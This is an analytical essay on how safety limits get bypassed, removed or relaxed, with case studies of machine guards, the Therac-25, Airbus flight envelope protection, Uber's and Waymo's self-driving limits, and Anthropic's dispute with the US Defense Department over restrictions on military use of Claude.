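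The resulting estimate, as quoted in Certifico's *EN ISO 12100*, is that people bypass about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines. It is based on respondents' reports, not on checks of a random sample of machines. Respondents might have missed bypasses that colleagues hid, or remembered the worst workshops most clearly.

The investigators found failings in the machines and in how companies organised work, as well as in people's behaviour. The insurers' national federation, DGUV, notes that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a protective device. More often, workers bypassed a device to save time, see the work better or avoid an interruption.

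An article in the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION starts from these motives and argues that rational workers and employers would not defeat a guard, or allow it, unless they gained something. The employer gets much of the extra output, while the worker usually suffers the injury. Yet workers also bypass guards for their own convenience. A worker who has reached past an open guard a thousand times without injury has little personal evidence of the danger.

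EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that respondents to a later German survey put the share of manipulated machines at more than a quarter, and that company management mostly tolerated the manipulation. The survey linked it to about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

The two surveys' figures, 37% and about 25%, are not directly comparable because the first is a percentage of guards and the second of machines. A machine with four guards is included if even one is bypassed. This should make the later figure higher, so the fall may reflect a real improvement. But the later survey also covered a wider range of industry, and its organisers recruited the 839 participants at trade fairs, in journals and through social media advertising. People who respond to an advertisement about bypassed guards may have unusual workplaces.

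An inspector can easily spot a permanently removed guard, but a temporary bypass is harder to catch because a worker can take the bypass wire off a switch before the inspector reaches the machine. Designers can discourage bypassing by using coded switches that respond only to their own key, or by having the machine check that a door switch changes whenever a worker would normally have opened the door.

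### Scoring the incentive to defeat

The insurers later published an assessment matrix for predicting which guards people will bypass. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, contains a similar method. An assessor lists every job that people do on a machine, including setting up, cleaning and repairs. For each job, the assessor asks whether people can do it with the guard working and how much easier, faster or more convenient it would be without the guard.

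This simplified example uses invented scores for a milling machine, which cuts metal behind an interlocked door. Each possible advantage of defeating the interlock scores 0 if absent, 1 if slight and 2 if considerable.

| Job | Saves time | Better view | Fewer interruptions | Total | Total after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a batch of parts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the first cut on a new part | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
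| Clearing metal chips | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The operator's reason to defeat the interlock arises during the other two jobs, so an assessor who considered only normal production would miss it. Suppose the operator clears chips 30 times in an eight-hour shift and loses 40 seconds each time while the machine stops and restarts. That adds up to 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. An operator who bypasses the interlock to clear chips may leave it bypassed all day, and so lose its protection during all three jobs.

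The designer could add a jet of fluid that washes most of the chips away, so that the operator has to open the door only five times. The loss then falls to a little over three minutes, or 0.7% of the shift. The designer could also add a mode for checking the first cut, in which the machine moves slowly with the door open, but only while the operator holds down a button. Both changes reduce g, the advantage of dropping the limit, without making bypassing more dangerous or raising the penalty for it.

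Designers need to use some judgement in reading the total, because a job that is impossible with the guard working needs a solution even if every other score is zero. The score also doesn't measure danger. People may have a stronger incentive to defeat a guard that protects them only from a splash of oil than one that prevents an amputation. Designers can use the method to see where to expect bypassing, but they still have to decide which cases matter most.

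Making a machine pleasant to use with its guards in place usually prevents bypassing more effectively than rules do. But a redesign costs the manufacturer money, and a buyer comparing prices may not notice that a cheaper machine wastes 20 minutes a shift.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) removed hardware interlocks from the design of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine sold from 1982, before any customer received the machine. AECL had earlier helped build the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which added computer control to older machines that could work without it. Both kept the older machines' hardware interlocks, so a software error couldn't easily cause an overdose.

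AECL designed the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine around its computer and left out some hardware interlocks, relying on software instead. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, say that companies were increasingly deciding that these interlocks weren't worth the expense, or were trusting software more than hardware. They give no figure for what AECL saved. The machine was also more compact than its predecessor, but mainly because of a new way of accelerating electrons, so AECL could have kept the interlocks and still sold a smaller machine.

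The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with a relatively weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

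This happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake, went back, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The software spent those eight seconds setting magnets and checked for changes only at the beginning. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The prescribed radiation dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across.

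The display showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, so the operator pressed a key to continue. She couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. He died from complications five months later. In April, the same operator made the same quick correction, and another patient died within three weeks.

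Operators had learned to ignore the radiotherapy machine's messages, much as developers click through permission prompts. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Nearly all the messages had been harmless, and the manual didn't explain them.

### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used the machine to train students, and he had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. Students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences caused the failures, and he traced the failures to the same software error.

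On the Therac-20, separate interlock circuits monitored the electron beam and stopped it from coming on when the settings were wrong. The students' mistake therefore only blew a fuse, while a similar mistake on the Therac-25 could kill someone. The interlocks also hid the software fault, because a blown fuse looked like a nuisance rather than a prevented overdose. Years without injuries on the Therac-20 were no evidence that its software was safe without them.

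AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors, reasoning that testing and use had reduced them. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. Recording how often an interlock acts is a better way to judge whether it is unnecessary. A record kept in Chicago would have shown it acting several times in a bad week.

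Outsiders also warned the company. After an overdose at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed how the machine read the turntable's position and said safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. The clinic's consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator requested one in November. AECL didn't install it at the time, and four of the six known overdoses came after the consultant's report.

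The last of these, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different programming error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and each time the software skipped its check of the turntable. Correcting the Tyler error would not have fixed this one, but a hardware interlock on the turntable could have prevented the overdose even if nobody had found the error.

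The people harmed were patients, who had no part in choosing the machine's design. AECL later faced lawsuits, but these came too late to change its original decision. The approval process didn't require anyone to test that decision either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked AECL only for a notification showing that the new machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Hospitals could add protection themselves, and a clinic in Vancouver added an interlock, though AECL called it redundant. Hospitals couldn't inspect the source code because AECL wouldn't release it.

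In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. AECL then added hardware that could stop the beam after a single excessive pulse and that checked the turntable independently. The company had presumably meant the original software checks to replace the interlocks, but patients were less protected until regulators and hospitals forced it to restore the protection. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where companies still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

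### Airbus's flight limits

Airbus has kept a strict limit on what pilots can do since the A320 entered service in 1988. Pilots steer with a sidestick that sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal operation, the computers prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft, banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. Engineers call this flight envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds and movements in which an aircraft can fly safely.

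Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, also uses computers to discourage dangerous movements, but it leaves the final decision to the pilot. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

Both approaches have reasonable arguments. An A320 pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. Supporters of Boeing's approach answer that pilots sometimes need to exceed the normal limits. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull of around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. However, a computer that enforced the limits might have prevented the dive.

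Airbus's protection can be dangerous if its sensors fail. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320, lost about 4,000 feet because frozen sensors caused its computers to wrongly detect an approaching stall. The crew regained normal control by switching off part of the system. Regulators then required a procedure in which pilots facing this problem remove the protection by switching off two of the three units that supply air data. The protection can also shut off when it would help the crew. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France A330, and the computers stopped protecting against a stall. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

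Airlines have bought the aircraft despite all this. In October 2025, the A320 family overtook the Boeing 737 as the most delivered jet airliner in history, with about 12,260 deliveries, although the 737 had a twenty-year head start.

The sales don't prove that the limits helped, because airlines also choose aircraft for their fuel use, price, seating, maintenance and delivery dates. Airbus also gave its models similar cockpits and handling, so pilots need less training to move between them. That similarity depends on the same computers that enforce the limits, but Airbus could have provided it without making the limits absolute. Airbus also benefited when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people and in which flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. A fair test would offer airlines two otherwise identical A320s, one with limits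 that pilots could override, but no airline has had that choice.

The sales show that an airliner with strict limits can still sell. Airbus has also published accident statistics showing that newer airliners with envelope protection have fewer crashes from loss of control. But that group includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override, so the comparison can't show whether a limit should be absolute.

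Pilots also gain very little from removing the protection. Normal flights stay far inside the limits, and a pilot might never reach one in a career, whereas a machinist may have to open an interlocked door every few minutes. If something goes wrong, the pilots are in danger along with the passengers, and the airline and manufacturer face enormous losses. Certification also works better for airliners than it did for the Therac-25. Regulators approve the flight-control software as part of the design, and an airline could not legally fly an aircraft with an unapproved version. Crews can still switch off parts of the system in flight, but this would normally appear in recorder data and maintenance logs.

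### Famous removals and unnoticed safeguards

Historical cases like these are a biased sample, because accidents lead to lawsuits, inquiries and articles, while safeguards that stay in place and work leave almost no written record. For example, few people would have heard of the fuses in Chicago if the Therac-25 had not killed patients in Texas.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an industry has 1,000 safeguards and removes 50 of them over ten years. Ten of the removals lead to accidents that become famous, and the other 40 do no serious harm. One of the 950 remaining safeguards becomes famous as a success. Removals then make up ten of the eleven well-known cases, or 91%, although the industry removed only 5% of its safeguards. The well-known cases also exaggerate how dangerous it is to remove a safeguard, because all ten of the famous removals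 did serious harm, compared with ten of all 50.

Some harmful removals go unnoticed too. Nobody can trace a particular asthma attack to one altered truck. Even the Therac-25's injuries were hard to recognise at first. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn in 1985, hospital staff x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern, and AECL told them its machine couldn't have caused the damage.

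The truck and machine-guard studies are more useful for judging how often limits disappear, because they report shares of a larger group instead of only listing disasters. In the German survey, 63% of protective devices remained in use even though many workers had something to gain by defeating them. By EPA's estimate, about 85% of the pickups had no known full removal, although some of them must have been altered in ways that its investigators didn't count. Both studies began with a known problem, however, since EPA chose these pickups partly because tampering seemed especially common among them, and the German insurers had seen bypassed guards in their accident investigations.

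A fairer history would start with every safeguard that an industry used in a given year and follow each one, whether or not anything happened to it. It would include the switches that stop a microwave oven when someone opens the door. Histories of safety rarely mention these switches, probably because few people want to run the oven with the door open.

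## Uber and Waymo: two ways to limit a driverless car

In early 2018 Uber and Waymo were both testing self-driving cars in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. They are easier to compare than trucks and airliners because they had the same weather, similar roads and the same lenient state rules. Uber had switched off one safeguard and cut back another before one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, kept tight limits on its cars and has been widening them since.

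### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 mph. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't assign legal blame.

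| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
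| 1.5 | 44 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a collision and holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her correctly. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to handle them.

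### Why nothing braked

Uber worried that its car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. So when avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited a second before braking, to give itself time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. It didn't warn the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the speed of impact and made a pedestrian more likely to survive.

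The one-second wait may have mattered less than Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g), but it could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. If it had started braking then under both limits, it would still have reached her at about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. These rough figures ignore the brakes' response time.

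The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. In 17, its system slowed the car enough to give her time to get past, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed (43 mph) at which the pedestrian braking worked. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy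 or slowed significantly.

The technical conflict was real, but Uber resolved it within nine months by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. The NTSB objected that Uber had switched off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities", which is nearly a definition of erosion. Uber's software did part of the same job, much as software took over from hardware interlocks in the Therac-25, but it braked later and less hard.

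### From two people to one

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to make up for these gaps. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to note anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. With the same staff, one-person crews can cover up to twice as many hours, so g, the advantage of dropping the limit, could have been as high as 100%. But Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

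The operator in Tempe was streaming a show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed, even though the second person's main job wasn't to watch the road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

Uber shares the blame with the operator. She had completed the loop 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Developers come to approve an agent's commands unread in the same way. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company knew that operators broke its phone rules, because in the eleven months to February 2018 supervisors caught 18 doing so and dismissed nine.

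The 50,000 laps were also poor evidence that one operator was enough, because they totaled only about 560,000 miles and American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven.

### Findings and allegations

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture", since Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

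The board did not find that commercial pressure caused the crash. The closest its findings come is Uber's own remark about running more cars. The press made stronger claims. Streetsblog (2018) repeated a story from The Information, a technology news site, in which two anonymous Uber sources said the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to react less to unidentified objects. Streetsblog also quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that cautious software brakes unnecessarily and makes the ride less comfortable.

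That is plausible, but Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so it had no customers to complain about the ride in March 2018. False alarms are also a safety problem, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

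### What followed for Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission a week later, and in May Uber closed its Tempe operation. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber had removed the one-second wait. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the wait, although this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

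In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash was only one reason. The unit was also losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had damaged Uber's main business. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

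### Waymo's limits

Uber had also restricted where its software could drive. An operator could switch it on only along routes Uber had mapped, and its rules excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. Waymo has one too. The important difference is that Uber's test cars depended on a person to take over when the software couldn't handle a situation, whereas Waymo's cars have to reach a safe state by themselves, usually by pulling over or stopping.

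Waymo chose this approach after an earlier one failed. In 2012 and 2013 Google lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways but needed someone ready to take over. The employees had promised to pay attention, but cameras recorded them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at freeway speed. Google concluded that the human check wouldn't work and abandoned partial automation, even though it could have sold that product years earlier. It accepted a harder engineering problem and a much smaller territory instead.

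In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of suburban Phoenix. It now usually enters a city in stages. The cars first drive with a specialist at the wheel, then without one but only for employees, then for people on a waiting list, and finally for anyone with the app. Waymo tends to add freeways later. In August 2026 it opened its Dallas service to everyone but still had to test driverless cars on the city's freeways before offering those routes.

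Stopping when unsure has its own disadvantages. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached dark traffic lights and sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they could go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked streets. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when the service was small, and would adapt them to its present size.

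### Rides, cities and miles

By early 2023 Waymo's cars had driven a million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, up from about 171 million six months earlier. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026.

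Waymo's service reached 14 cities at the beginning of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Within a week in late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

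### Comparing the cars with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and compares Waymo's crashes per mile, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities, using police records and state estimates of distance driven.

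Waymo's crash records aren't directly comparable with those for human drivers, because Waymo must report even a scrape to the federal regulator, while people never report many of their crashes. Kusano and colleagues therefore focused on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

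Waymo has since applied similar methods to its record up to June 2026. These are its figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
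| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The reduction varies by area mainly because the estimated human crash rates do. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the estimated rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Some of that gap may come from how local police record crashes. Waymo's rate would still be lower in all five areas even if the true human rates were half of these estimates. For serious injuries, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Deaths are too rare for a comparison, since average drivers would cause only three or four over this distance.

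Outside evidence mostly supports Waymo's safety results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, so modern braking systems don't explain the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes for all companies that report them, which avoids mileage estimates. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in crashes at intersections. The Drive describes another study that found fewer crashes per mile but stresses that the data are limited.

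The most important gap is in road coverage. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and the published comparison covers only five areas, although the service operates in more than ten.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise also began with restricted areas and hours. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then followed its rule for reaching a safe place and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The rule didn't keep her safe because the car had misjudged what had just happened. Cruise didn't at first tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on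 Cruise, and the service no longer exists.

Tesla took the route Google had rejected. It sells partial automation to ordinary drivers, who must supervise it, and has built a robotaxi service from the same technology. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, and by August the fleet appeared to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

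In July, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covers every injury, this is weak evidence of safety. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, an ordinary driver would have 1.2 injury crashes on average over that distance, and about a 29% chance of having none.

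*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total passed a million miles by early September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of the company, interprets the latest federal crash reports as showing that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles. Both writers have strong views on Tesla, and the distances are still too short to settle the matter.

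### Relaxed or eroded?

From outside, Waymo's growing service area looks much like a limit lost to commercial pressure, because customers want to travel further and the company earns more when they do. A limit can also become less necessary as the cars improve. If they now handle freeways well, lifting a ban on freeways gives up little protection.

Whether a company relaxed a limit on evidence or let it erode depends on what the company knew before the change. It relaxed the limit on evidence if it had decided in advance what result would justify the change, got that result in conditions close to the new ones, and would restore the limit if harm rose. The change was probably erosion if the company made it mainly because the limit was expensive or annoying, and hadn't measured what the limit prevented.

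Uber's move to one operator fails this test. With the tablet, one person could enter the notes, but Uber had no good evidence that one person would keep watching the road.

Waymo does much better than Uber. It publishes the criteria for its safety reviews, opens cities in stages, and releases crash data that others can check. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an early Waymo study covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The figure for 271 million miles is 82%. The methods changed somewhat between the two estimates, but there is no sign that expansion has made the cars more dangerous.

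However, the evidence for a new place is always thin at first. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better in a new city, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. It has had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, with about a 15% chance of none. Nobody can collect 14 million miles of evidence before opening a city, so Waymo has to rely on milder crashes, on simulation, and on the assumption that skills learned in one city work in the next. That assumption is reasonable for similar streets, but less so for freeways or for snow in Denver.

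Waymo's willingness to go back is also uncertain. In late 2025 its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, but recalled its software in December to correct the fault. Nobody had been hurt, so the incidents did not affect the injury figures.

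Tesla has published too little for anyone to apply the test properly. It kept its monitors longer than its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted, which suggests that evidence played some part. But the public doesn't know what result persuaded the company to remove them.

### Alphabet's money and the regulators

Waymo could keep a limit that would have bankrupted a smaller company because it had a rich parent. Alphabet, which also owns Google, could pay for eleven years of work before the public service opened in 2020. Waymo's success therefore doesn't show that the market rewards restraint. A start-up that needed revenue in 2013 might well have sold the freeway system and told drivers to pay attention. Money doesn't fully explain Waymo's success, since General Motors also spent heavily on Cruise and then gave up.

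States, rather than customers, stopped the less careful companies. Arizona suspended Uber and California suspended Cruise, but only after someone had been badly hurt in each case. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) noted that the federal regulator did not certify self-driving cars before companies put them on the road. Still, the suspensions made the companies bear far more of the consequences than a fine would have. They also left Waymo with fewer rivals while it was expanding.

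Waymo's caution may also be a result of its technology rather than a cause of it. A company whose cars can already provide a useful service within a small area loses less by staying there. Uber's cars were far from ready to work without operators, so the company had more to gain from testing faster.

Commercial pressure on Waymo is likely to increase. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and Tesla now runs driverless cars in some of the same cities.

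## Anthropic's limits on military use

State governments stopped Uber and Cruise by withdrawing permission to operate. In early 2026, a government customer pushed for fewer restrictions instead. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the armed forces use Claude for anything legal. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions and lost the department as a customer.

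### The two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for this work to allow offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the military terms always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

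Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The company refused to allow two uses, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

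These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the department's prompts, so the department could have broken its promise without Anthropic noticing.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions on its use. Anthropic agreed in private to drop most of them, before the public argument over the last two began.

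On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and that the threats contradicted each other because one implied Claude was dangerous and the other implied it was essential.

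The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never signed one. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

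### What each side said it was defending

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and had offered to help with research on making them reliable, but the department hadn't accepted. If evidence showed that the systems had become reliable, Anthropic could lift this limit, much as Waymo expanded its service to freeways.

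Amodei's objection to surveillance gets stronger as AI improves. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that some of this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up, so a promise to obey the law was not enough for him.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said the company had proposed in December that officials call it in real time when they wanted an exception. He also feared that Anthropic could alter or disable a model during fighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation,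 reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he didn't object to that use.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, sided with the department. Joel Thayer of the institute argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that armed forces face serious uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

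The department also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic refused. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the restrictions barely limited the armed forces' daily use. The department was objecting to a supplier having any say, and perhaps also to losing the freedom to change its mind later.

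### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected.

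| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| **Enforcement** | Contract only | Contract, access only through the cloud, filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

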